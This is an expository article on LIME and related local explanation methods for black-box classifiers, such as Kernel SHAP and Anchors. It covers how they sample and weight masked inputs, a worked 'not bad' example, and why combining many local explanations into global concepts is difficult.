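# LIME and other local explanations of black-box models, and the problem of combining them into high-level concepts

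## What is a local explanation, and what would it mean to combine many of them?

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave its output for one input, such as why it labelled a photograph a wolf or an email spam. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the most common methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME removes parts of the input, records how the model's output changes, and uses those changes to estimate how much each part mattered. It explains one input at a time, but people who build or inspect a model usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model that sorts animal photographs relies on the background. One way to find out is to combine many local explanations.

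### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a deliberately bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple model (logistic regression on image features from Google's Inception network) to tell the two animals apart. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

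They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The other two were a husky in snow that the classifier took for a wolf, and a wolf without snow that it took for a husky. The students had to say whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent. The number of students who had done so rose from 12 before the explanations to 25 afterwards, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

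The study is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, and twelve students had spotted the snow unaided, from pictures that included two telling mistakes. Everybody also looked at the pictures twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the rise may come from looking again.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger version of the 2016 experiment and added the controls it lacked. Each of their 242 participants learned to predict a husky-or-wolf classifier's answers from bare pictures, from pictures with a heatmap unrelated to the model, or from pictures with one of six kinds of explanation, which did not include LIME. They saw no explanations during the tests. By the third round, participants who had trained on bare pictures predicted the classifier's answers correctly 62.9% of the time, and those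 who had trained with the unrelated heatmap did so 61.4% of the time. Participants who had trained with Grad-CAM, which reads the network's internals, scored 84.1%, and those who had trained with occlusion, which covers up parts of the picture much as LIME does, scored 78.1%. Three of the six methods beat bare pictures by a statistically significant margin. So the 2016 result looks broadly sound, in that highlighted regions can help people notice that a classifier relies on the background.

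But the explanations only highlighted patches, without labelling them as snow. The students had to recognise the snow themselves, notice that it recurred across "wolf" predictions, and know that it isn't part of a wolf. This is easy with ten photographs. The problem of combining local explanations is how to do the same work by machine for thousands of inputs, without knowing beforehand what to look for.

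### From weights to concepts

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a probability. If the class is "wolf", then $f(x)$ is the model's probability that photograph $x$ shows a wolf. A model with many classes can be treated as one such function per class. For one picture in the LIME paper, Inception gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, and LIME explained each of the three separately.

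A black box is a model that one uses only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. Users may choose to treat a model this way, or they may have no alternative. Many widely used language models are closed, and outsiders can reach them only through a programming interface (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026, *Rule of Thumb*). A method that needs only inputs and outputs is model-agnostic, meaning that it applies to any model. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, a companion to the LIME paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that this is useful in practice. One can explain a text classifier in terms of words even when the classifier itself works on strings of numbers that represent them, and one can compare two quite different models by explaining both in the same terms.

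To explain $f(x)$, such a method first cuts $x$ into components, the parts that it can switch on or off. Components are usually words in a text and superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) in a photograph. In a sound recording they may be stretches of time. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks each component as removed (0) or kept (1). The method runs the model on many masked versions of $x$ and uses the outputs to compute a weight for each component, positive if the component raises the probability of the class and negative if it lowers it. The local explanation of an input with $d$ components is therefore a list of $d$ numbers, $(w_1, \dots, w_d)$. For an image, one can draw these weights as a saliency map, which shows how much each region influenced the prediction.

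The list applies only to $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues state that a feature can matter a lot near one input and hardly at all over the whole range of inputs, or the reverse. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole class of inputs or a whole dataset. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a medical model, where a local explanation covers why one patient received a diagnosis and a global explanation covers why a set of patients receives it in general.

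"The model relies on snow" is a global explanation that contains a concept, snow. Papers use the word "concept" differently. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) takes it by default to mean a notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear" or "fluffy ear", and, for images, a meaningful region. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function $c$ from inputs to numbers between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Here, a concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in many inputs, which is close to both definitions.

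Under the formal definition, a component such as the fourth superpixel of one photograph exists only in that photograph, whereas a concept such as $c_{\text{snow}}$ has a value for every photograph. The claim that the model relies on snow therefore relates two functions, $f$ and $c_{\text{snow}}$, over a whole collection of inputs. A local explanation gives weights for the patches of a single $x$, and even a thousand local explanations do not include a rule for deciding which patches are snow.

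"Snow" may not have been the right word, either. The husky classifier also predicted "wolf" when the background at the bottom of the picture was light, so a student who wrote "snow" and a student who wrote "pale ground" could have pointed to the same patches. Saliency maps only indicate where the relevant information is, and, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) puts it, "it is still up to the human to assign meaning" to it. This may be why explanations sometimes fail to help. When Colin and colleagues gave 241 other participants photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, none of the six methods improved their predictions of the model's answers. Colin and colleagues hypothesize that people needed to know *what* about a region mattered as well as where it was. For example, highlighting an ear does not show whether the model responds to its being pointed or its being broad.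 The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a correlation, in which the explanations helped less the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked.

### Why people want a global view

The most pressing reason is to find shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world, like the snow. In a well-known example, about a fifth of the horse images for a photo classifier carried a copyright tag, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that the model relied more on the tag than on the horse itself. If an inspector reads the explanations of ten randomly chosen horse images, the chance that none of the images contains a tag is $0.8^{10}$, about 11%. If only one image in a hundred had the tag, the chance would be about 90%. *Reproducibility study on how to find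 Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) notes that sensible-looking heatmaps for some inputs cannot establish that a model avoids shortcuts, because not every input contains one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) calls reading more of them by hand infeasible, particularly when the behaviour appears in only a small fraction of the data.

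*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible shortcut if the person looking already knows about the shortcut. When the shortcut was unknown, the methods tested could not conclusively detect it. The husky experiment hides this difficulty because snow behind a wolf is a very easy shortcut to guess. A hospital's marker on a chest X-ray, which Delzer and Bender cite as the real basis of one pneumonia detector's predictions, is much harder to guess.

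People also want a global view when they have to choose between models. Ribeiro and colleagues had two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". They had trained the second after deleting many features that would not generalise. The first scored higher on held-out posts from the same collection (94.0% to 88.6%) but lower on a fresh collection of religious and atheist web pages (57.3% to 69.0%), so anyone going by the usual test score would have deployed the worse model. A LIME explanation showed that the first classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either belief.

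According to *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), global methods mostly serve developers and validators, such as auditors and fairness reviewers, while local ones better serve the people who operate a system or are subject to its decisions. Outside auditors often have only black-box access, so explaining many inputs locally requires a large number of queries to the model. Rawal and colleagues put LIME's default at 5,000 queries per explanation, or five million for a thousand inputs.

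### Choosing, adding and grouping

"Combining" local explanations can mean three different tasks, and they need different things.

One way is to choose a few explanations out of many and leave a person to combine them, as the students did. This requires a budget, which is the number of explanations the person is willing to read, and a standard for a good selection. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted selections that cover the important components without repetition. But recognising repetition requires knowing when a component of one explanation is the same as a component of another. For documents, they could treat the same word as the same component. For photographs, they wrote that the measure of importance must be comparable across the superpixels of different images, suggested colour histograms as a possibility, and left the question to future work.

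Another way to combine local explanations is to sum or average the weights of recurring components, giving each component one score over the whole dataset. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) describes this as a route to a global explanation of text models, but warns that the scores come from methods designed for a single decision. Averaging $w_{ij}$, the weight of component $j$ in input $i$, over all inputs makes sense only if $j$ refers to the same thing in each of them.

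In a table, a feature means the same thing in every row. If the third column is age, it is age for every patient. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) relies on this to build summaries from local explanations, and treats speech and image recognition as a different kind of domain. Methods that produce a global explanation directly may need shared features too. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for a small set of features such that inputs agreeing on them will probably receive the same label, and two inputs can agree on a feature only if both have it. In text, words can be matched across documents by spelling, though imperfectly, since "bank" has at least two meanings. Photographs have no comparable way to match features. Superpixels are numbered arbitrarily, and the same pixel position may show sky in one picture and a paw in the next.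 Schrouff and colleagues observe that a pixel's importance applies only to one image, so one cannot simply average it across images to learn which pixels matter for a class.

What the photographs lack is a correspondence: a matching of components in different inputs that count as the same thing. One can think of it as a label $k$ attached to every pair of an input and one of its components. Let $P_k$ be the set of all pairs with label $k$. Then a score for $k$ over the dataset could be

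$$S_k = \frac{1}{|P_k|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P_k} w_{ij}.$$

This is one example of an aggregation, meaning any rule that turns many local explanations into one summary. The formula is simple once the labels exist, but a different formula can change which concept ranks first. In an invented example, a watermark has a weight of 0.5 in a fifth of the images, and a mane has a weight of 0.15 in all of them. Averaging over only the images that contain each feature ranks the watermark first, at 0.5 to 0.15. Averaging over all images instead lowers the watermark's score to 0.1, which puts the mane first. Adding weights also assumes that a weight of 0.5 means the same thing in every input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn in their companion paper that local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model can use a feature differently depending on what else is present.

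The remaining task is to group different components under a single concept, such as a white patch of snow behind one wolf and a greyish, trampled patch under another. Unlike adding, which can rely on a correspondence between components where the data supply one, grouping has to create the correspondence. This requires a measure of similarity, a second model that names regions, or people who name them. It also requires a decision about how fine the groups should be. If fresh snow, dirty snow and snow on branches become three concepts, an important feature may look like three minor ones. If snow is grouped with clouds and white fur, the score describes a mixture of all three.

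Grouping local explanations cannot answer some questions about a model. If snow and pale ground occur together in every photograph, the same patches with the same weights fit either label, so the grouping cannot show which of the two the model relies on. To tell them apart, one would have to show the model a photograph with pale ground but no snow, such as a wolf on white sand.

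## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME runs the black box on randomly masked copies of the input and scores each copy by how close it is to the original. It then fits a linear model that predicts the black box's output from which components are present, counting errors on the closest copies most heavily. The coefficients of this linear model are the weights that make up the explanation. *LIME*, a blog post of April 2016 that accompanied the software, uses the sentence "I hate this movie" as an example. LIME would run the classifier on "I hate movie", "I this movie", "I movie" and so on, and if the predictions changed mainly when "hate" was missing, "hate" would get a large weight.

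The linear model is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the black box, but it only has to do so near one input. According to O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a walk-through from the same year, the key intuition is that this is much easier than imitating the black box everywhere.

### Splitting the input and removing parts of it

For a text, the components are its distinct words. By default, LIME removes a word by deleting every occurrence of it (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). If "good" appears ten times in a review, LIME deletes all ten together and gives "good" a single weight. So even within one document, LIME treats words with the same spelling as the same component. Users whose classifier depends on word order can switch this off. Each position in the text then becomes its own component, and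 the software replaces each removed word with a placeholder.

For an image, the components are superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a removed superpixel as greyed out, but according to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, the software by default fills it with its own average colour. They point out that if the replacement looks almost the same as the original patch, the patch may get a weight near zero even when it matters to the model. A smooth patch of snow would barely change when filled with its average colour, so the default setting could miss the feature that the husky classifier relied on. The user can choose a fixed replacement colour instead.

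Table columns need a different treatment because most models don't accept a row with a missing value, such as no age. LIME cuts each numerical column into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data. A component is "on" if the altered row falls into the same bin as the row being explained, as *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) sets out formally. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a column whose value is 4, in a bin that runs from 2 to 7. The component's weight estimates the effect of being between 2 and 7 compared with being outside that range, so it can't be used to tell whether 5 would be better than 4.

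With tables, LIME also has to turn each bin back into a number, because the model needs numbers as input. It draws this number at random from a normal distribution fitted to the bin and cut off at its edges, which Sokol and colleagues identify as an extra source of randomness in the explanations. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) mentions two other packages, one that chooses the bins separately for each row and one that uses no bins, so two programs that both offer "LIME" for tables may disagree about the same prediction.

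Turning a component "off" therefore means deleting a word from a text, blurring out a patch of a picture or changing a value in a table. A weight is always relative to what replaced the component. Switching components on and off also can't capture some properties, such as a sepia tint, which doesn't belong to any particular superpixel.

### Sampling masks and querying the model

With $d$ components there are $2^d$ possible masks. A review with 20 distinct words has about a million, and a photograph with 100 superpixels has about $10^{30}$, so LIME tries only a random sample of them, by default 5,000 for texts and tables and 1,000 for images.

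The software draws the masks differently for texts and images. For a text with $d$ distinct words, it picks a number from 1 to $d$ uniformly at random and removes that many randomly chosen words. A review with 20 distinct words is therefore as likely to lose one of them as all twenty. For an image, it removes each superpixel independently with probability 1/2. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of the copies lose between 40 and 60 of them, and a copy practically never loses only one or two.

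LIME feeds each copy to the model and records the output. A classifier returns the probabilities of all its classes at once, so the same queries can serve several explanations. By default, the image version uses one batch of queries to explain the five most probable classes. In the O'Reilly walk-through, Google's Inception network classified a picture of a tree frog holding a heart as most likely a tree frog, and gave lower probabilities to "pool table" and "balloon". The explanation for "tree frog" highlighted the face, and the one for "pool table" highlighted the frog's hands and eyes, which look rather like billiard balls on green cloth.

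### Weighting the copies by closeness

A review that has lost one word reveals more about the model's behaviour near the original than a review that has lost nearly all of them. LIME therefore gives every copy a sample weight, which determines how much an error on that copy counts in the fit. (It is separate from the weights of the components, which are the result.) Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential kernel:

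$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the mask, $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original and the masked copy, and $\sigma$ is the width of the kernel. The original has distance 0 and sample weight 1. The sample weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows, and faster when $\sigma$ is small.

For texts and images, the software measures the cosine distance between the mask and a list of ones. If $s$ of the $d$ components are missing, this distance is $1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}$, so it depends only on the share of components removed, not on which ones. The software writes the kernel with $2\nu^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$ and sets $\nu$ to 0.25. With these settings, a copy missing a tenth of its components has a sample weight of 0.98. The weight falls to 0.50 when half are missing, 0.14 when three quarters are missing, and 0.02 when nine tenths are missing.

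The default neighbourhood is therefore wide. A review with half its vocabulary missing still counts half as much as the intact one. The kernel makes even less difference for images, since nearly every copy has lost about half its superpixels, and 96% of the copies get weights between 0.34 and 0.67. At the default settings, an image's "local" neighbourhood consists mostly of pictures that are about half hidden. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and the choice can matter a good deal.

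### Fitting a short linear model

LIME's general objective balances accuracy against simplicity:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$G$ is a family of simple models, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a candidate $g$ imitates the black box $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. Nothing in the formula requires a linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues mention decision trees, for which $\Omega$ could be the depth of the tree. In practice they choose linear models,

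$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d,$$

where $z_j$ is the mask's entry for component $j$. The loss is the weighted squared error over the sampled masks, writing $x_z$ for the copy of $x$ that mask $z$ produces:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short enough to read. It is zero if at most $K$ of the weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise. Finding the best $K$ components exactly would mean comparing every possible set of them, and there are about ten billion ways to pick 10 words out of 50. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use a shortcut they call K-Lasso. The Lasso is a form of regression that adds $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$ to the squared error, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. When $\lambda$ is very large, all of them are zero. As $\lambda$ shrinks, components gain nonzero weights one after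 another, and K-Lasso uses this sequence to select $K$ of them. The Lasso also shrinks the weights of the components it keeps, so LIME discards those values and refits the $K$ components by weighted least squares, without the Lasso penalty.

The LIME software differs slightly from the published method. According to its documentation, the Lasso is only one option for choosing components. If the user asks for six components or fewer, the software adds them one at a time by default. If the user asks for more, it fits all the components together and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squares of the weights. Mardaoui and Garreau regard that penalty as negligible for ordinary documents, because there are thousands of samples and only a few dozen words.

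| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | distinct words | quickshift superpixels | columns, cut at the quartiles |
| Removal | delete every occurrence | fill with average colour | use a value from another bin |
| Model queries | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25, with the distance multiplied by 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
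| Components in the result | 10 | all, of which the display shows 5 | 10 |

One can read the weights as approximate changes in probability. In an example from the April 2016 post, a random forest assigned a newsgroup message to "atheism" with probability 0.57. LIME gave weights of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", two words left over from the message header. Deleting both should lower the probability to about $0.57 - 0.14 - 0.12 = 0.31$, and the post reports a result close to that. Subtracting weights this way works when the effects of the words are additive.

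### A worked example: "not bad"

They often do not add up. Take an invented review that contains the phrase "not bad", and treat those two words as the only components, with the rest of the review fixed. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities that the review is positive:

- 0.8 with both words
- 0.4 with "not" alone
- 0.1 with "bad" alone
- 0.5 with neither

There are only four masks, so LIME can try them all. If all four count equally, the weight of a word is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "not" this is $(0.8 + 0.4)/2 - (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3$. For "bad" it is $(0.8 + 0.1)/2 - (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0$. The constant $w_0$ is 0.3, so the surrogate predicts 0.6 for the full text, while the classifier outputs 0.8.

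We can now give closer copies more weight. If $D^2$ is the number of missing words and $\sigma^2 = 1/\ln 2$, the kernel halves the sample weight with each missing word, which gives 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each single word and 0.25 for neither. In a weighted least-squares fit, the errors multiplied by their sample weights must sum to zero over all the copies, over those that contain "not", and over those that contain "bad". With four copies, the errors must therefore be $c$ for the full text, $-2c$ for each single word and $4c$ for neither. In any linear model, including the surrogate, the prediction for both words, minus the two predictions for single words, plus the prediction for neither, is zero. The same sum over the classifier's outputs is $0.8 - 0.4 - 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8$, so the same sum over the errors must also be 0.8. This gives $c + 2c + 2c + 4c = 9c = 0.8$, so $c$ is about 0.09.

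| Words present | Classifier | Surrogate, equal sample weights | Surrogate, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| **Weight of "not"** | | **+0.30** | **+0.43** |
| **Weight of "bad"** | | **0** | **+0.13** |

Both columns use the same classifier and the same review. Changing only the kernel has moved "bad" from irrelevant to mildly positive. With an extremely narrow kernel, the weights approach +0.7 and +0.4, the drops in probability from deleting each word on its own. That surrogate matches the classifier exactly on the full text, but it predicts a probability of −0.3 for the text with neither word.

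No choice of kernel repairs the fit, because the trouble lies in the linear form. An exact description of this classifier needs a term for the pair:

$$f = 0.5 - 0.1\,z_{\text{not}} - 0.4\,z_{\text{bad}} + 0.8\,z_{\text{not}} z_{\text{bad}}$$

Each word on its own lowers the probability, but the two together raise it. A linear surrogate has no term for this interaction, so it spreads the 0.8 over the constant and the weights of the two words. With equal sample weights, "bad" gets a weight of zero because it lowers the probability by 0.4 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.4 when "not" is present. A reader could wrongly conclude from this zero that the classifier ignores the word.

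Along with the weights, the software returns $R^2$, which can warn of a poor fit. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, where 1 is a perfect fit. In this example it is 0.36 with equal sample weights and 0.59 with the kernel, but a user who looks only at the highlighted words would not see it.

Images have the same difficulty. Garreau and Mardaoui show that when the kernel is very wide and the samples are many, the weight of superpixel $j$ approaches

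$$2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x_z) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_z)]\bigr),$$

that is, twice the difference between the average output when the superpixel is present and the average output overall. For "not" above, the formula gives $2(0.6 - 0.45) = 0.3$, the same as the equal-weight fit. It should also be a fair approximation to what the image version computes at its default settings, since the kernel treats nearly all the copies alike there.

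They apply their analysis to a simple detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape is split across $p$ superpixels, each of them gets a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$, and LIME runs on a handwritten digit agreed with this. A shape that fits inside one superpixel gives it a weight of 1. When the same shape lies across four superpixels, each gets about 0.125, although removing any one of them would change the output from 1 to 0. The size of a weight therefore depends partly on where the segmentation algorithm places the superpixel boundaries, which makes weights hard to compare between images.

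Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, apart from sampling noise and the small ridge penalty, LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each model. LIME's explanation of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, is therefore the average of its explanations of the trees. Mardaoui and Garreau prove the same for text. They also show that if the black box is itself linear, LIME gives each word a weight roughly equal to its coefficient in the model times its value in the document, which is the word's contribution to the model's output.

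### The original test of faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features that a model actually uses. They used models that people can read, because nobody knows the right answer for a neural network. They trained a logistic regression and a decision tree to tell positive reviews from negative ones, once on 2,000 book reviews and once on 2,000 DVD reviews. Each model could use at most ten features for any one review. They then used LIME to pick ten words for each test review and counted how many of the features the model had used were among them. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those features, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

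"Why Should I Trust You?" compares LIME with several methods, including one that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. That method did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because changing a single feature in a tree often has no effect on the output. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect features that have no effect when changed alone.

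The result is good evidence that LIME can find the right words in a simple text model, but the test was easy. The readable models used no more features than LIME could list. The score counted only whether a feature appeared, so an explanation of "not bad" that listed both words would have received a perfect score even if their weights had the wrong size or sign. Ribeiro and colleagues also used 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the software's default, and tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation.

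Another of their simulations did depend on the sizes of the weights. They labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed the black box's answer. A simulated user who saw only the explanation had to guess whether a prediction was untrustworthy, by removing the untrustworthy words from the surrogate and checking whether the surrogate's prediction changed. LIME beat the three rival methods for all four black boxes they tried, including a random forest of 1,000 trees. But LIME fits its surrogate to the black box's answers on texts with several words deleted at once, so one would expect it to do well on this test.

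In the 2016 paper, explaining one prediction with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a 1,000-tree forest, and about ten minutes for the Inception network, though these figures are now mainly of historical interest. Almost all of the time is spent running the model, so it depends on the model's speed and the number of samples, not on the size of the dataset.

### Which steps later variants change

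Sokol and colleagues complain that people often mistake LIME for the whole idea of explaining a prediction with a local surrogate, when it is one set of choices among many. Researchers have since varied nearly all of those choices. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, sort close to fifty variants by which of four steps they alter: generating the features, generating the samples, attributing importance (which covers both the kernel and the fit), and presenting the explanation. Most change the sampling or the attribution, and only about a dozen change the presentation.

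Changing the features gives the explanation different components. One variant replaces quickshift with Segment Anything, a large image-segmentation model, to get regions that people recognise more easily. Changes to sampling mostly try to avoid giving the model strange inputs. For text, one variant swaps words for similar ones instead of deleting them, so the inputs remain ordinary sentences. This also changes what a word's weight means. If "poor" replaces "bad", the phrase still means much the same, so a small weight for "bad" may only show that the model responds similarly to both words.

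It is hard to tell how much these changes help. Knab and colleagues could not find code for about half of the methods they reviewed, and many of the papers compared a new variant only with standard LIME.

The "not bad" problem calls for a different surrogate. One variant in the survey fits a quadratic model, which can include the missing term for a pair of words. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) replace the linear model with a tree for tabular data. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the samples, convert it into a small neural network with gradual instead of abrupt splits, and train that network to minimize the same kind of weighted squared error. They report that it imitates the black box more closely than the usual surrogates on several standard datasets. Nine of the thirteen earlier variants they list still fit some kind of linear model.

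The linear form has lasted partly because it gives one number per component. A tree that split on "not" and then on "bad" would reproduce all four outputs of the example exactly, but "bad" would lower the probability on one branch and raise it on the other. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos still reduce each explanation to a list of importance scores when they measure its stability. A single score for "bad" would leave out its dependence on "not", which the tree captures.

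## What do other local model-agnostic explainers give instead of LIME's weights?

Like LIME, Kernel SHAP, Anchors and several later methods query the black box on altered copies of one input. Instead of LIME's weights, they use the outputs to compute shares of the model's output, rules, or the position of the nearest decision boundary. When combining many explanations, it matters whether the numbers mean the same thing for every input and whether each explanation specifies which other inputs it applies to. LIME's weights meet neither condition. They changed with the kernel in the "not bad" example, and they don't come with a distance up to which they hold.

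### Kernel SHAP: dividing up the change in output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea behind Kernel SHAP from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each receives the average amount by which the winnings rise when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. In an explanation, the members are the components and the winnings are the model's output.

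In the "not bad" review, the classifier's probability is 0.5 with neither word, 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.8 with both. Two words can join in two orders:

| Order of joining | "not" adds | "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| "bad", then "not" | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+0.3** | **0** |

The two values sum to 0.3, the difference between the output with both words and the output with neither. The values sum to this difference for any model, because the changes in output add up to it in each order.

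In general, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the components in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of component $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the components of $S$ come before $j$. An exact calculation needs all $2^d$ masks. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear regression like LIME's gives the same numbers if it has no complexity penalty and if a mask that keeps $s$ of the $d$ components has the sample weight

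$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

Kernel SHAP runs this regression on a sample of masks. It gives infinite weight to the full input and the empty one, so the surrogate must match the model at both. In the example, this fixes the constant at 0.5 and the sum of the two word weights at 0.3. The two single-word copies count equally, and the best remaining fit is 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". LIME with equal sample weights gave the same word weights, but the methods agree like this only when there are two components. Even here, LIME's surrogate did not match the classifier on the full text.

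This kernel is not local in LIME's sense. For a 20-word text, a copy that keeps only one word gets the same weight as a copy that loses only one, and almost 50,000 times the weight of a copy that keeps ten. The surrogate can also fit poorly on copies that keep only some of the words, even though the sum is exact. For example, it predicts 0.8 for "not" alone, where the classifier gives 0.4.

The main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that give each component one number, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The values sum to the output (counting the constant), anything missing from the input gets zero, and a component's value never falls when the model changes so that the component contributes at least as much as before in every context. Lundberg and Lee also asked 30 people to divide the credit for a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough, where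 either symptom alone would have scored 5 and neither would have scored 0. The most common answer was much closer to the Shapley values, which are 1 and 1, than to LIME's. But people asked to divide a total tend to give answers that sum to it, so the task favoured Shapley values. A value of 1 for fever also doesn't show that fever adds 5 on its own and subtracts 3 when there is already a cough.

The theorem also depends on how "absent" is defined. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. One can fill an absent column with values drawn regardless of the columns that are present, or with values that tend to occur with them. The two definitions agree only if the columns are independent. Suppose a table lists income in both dollars and euros, and the model uses only the dollar column. The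 euro column gets no credit under the first definition but half the credit under the second, since either column reveals the income. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the second way, but Kernel SHAP assumes independence and so computes the first.

The fixed total helps with aggregation. For Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, LIME's weights added up to half as much when the shape lay across four superpixels as when it fitted inside one. The Shapley values would add up to 1 in both cases, with 0.25 for each of the four superpixels in the first. More complicated models don't guarantee equal totals, and the scale can also differ slightly between inputs, because Kernel SHAP measures every total from the output on the empty input. If "absent" means deleted, the empty text is the same for every review. But if each superpixel is filled with its average colour, each photograph becomes a different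 blurred picture with its own starting output.

### Anchors: what is enough to keep the prediction

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces LIME's weights with a rule. An anchor is a set of input components. If these components stay, the model almost always predicts the same label, whatever happens to the rest of the input.

Let $y(x)$ be the label the model predicts for $x$, and let $D_x$ be the distribution from which the method draws altered copies $z$. A rule $A$ has a precision and a coverage:

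$$\text{prec}(A) = P\bigl(y(z) = y(x) \mid A \text{ holds for } z\bigr), \qquad \text{cov}(A) = P\bigl(A \text{ holds for } z\bigr).$$

The method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, usually 0.95.

Suppose the classifier calls a review positive when the probability is above 0.5, and that each word outside the rule is equally likely to stay or go. With "not" fixed, the label is positive if "bad" stays (0.8) and negative if it goes (0.4), so the rule "not" has a precision of 0.5. The rule "bad" has the same precision. Fixing both words lowers the coverage from a half to a quarter but raises the precision to 1, so the pair is the anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues obtained the same anchor from a neural network for the sentence "This movie is not bad". For a sentence with "not good", those two words were the anchor for a negative label.

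So "bad" is indispensable even though its Shapley value is zero. But the anchor does not show that either word alone would lower the probability, or whether the probability for the full text was 0.8 or 0.51.

The search begins with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Testing every candidate thoroughly would take too many queries, so the method keeps sampling the candidate with the best precision so far and the one that could still turn out to be better, until it can tell them apart. It carries the ten best candidates into the next round so that one poor early choice doesn't ruin the result. Because the method estimates precision from samples, the final rule meets the precision threshold only with high probability.

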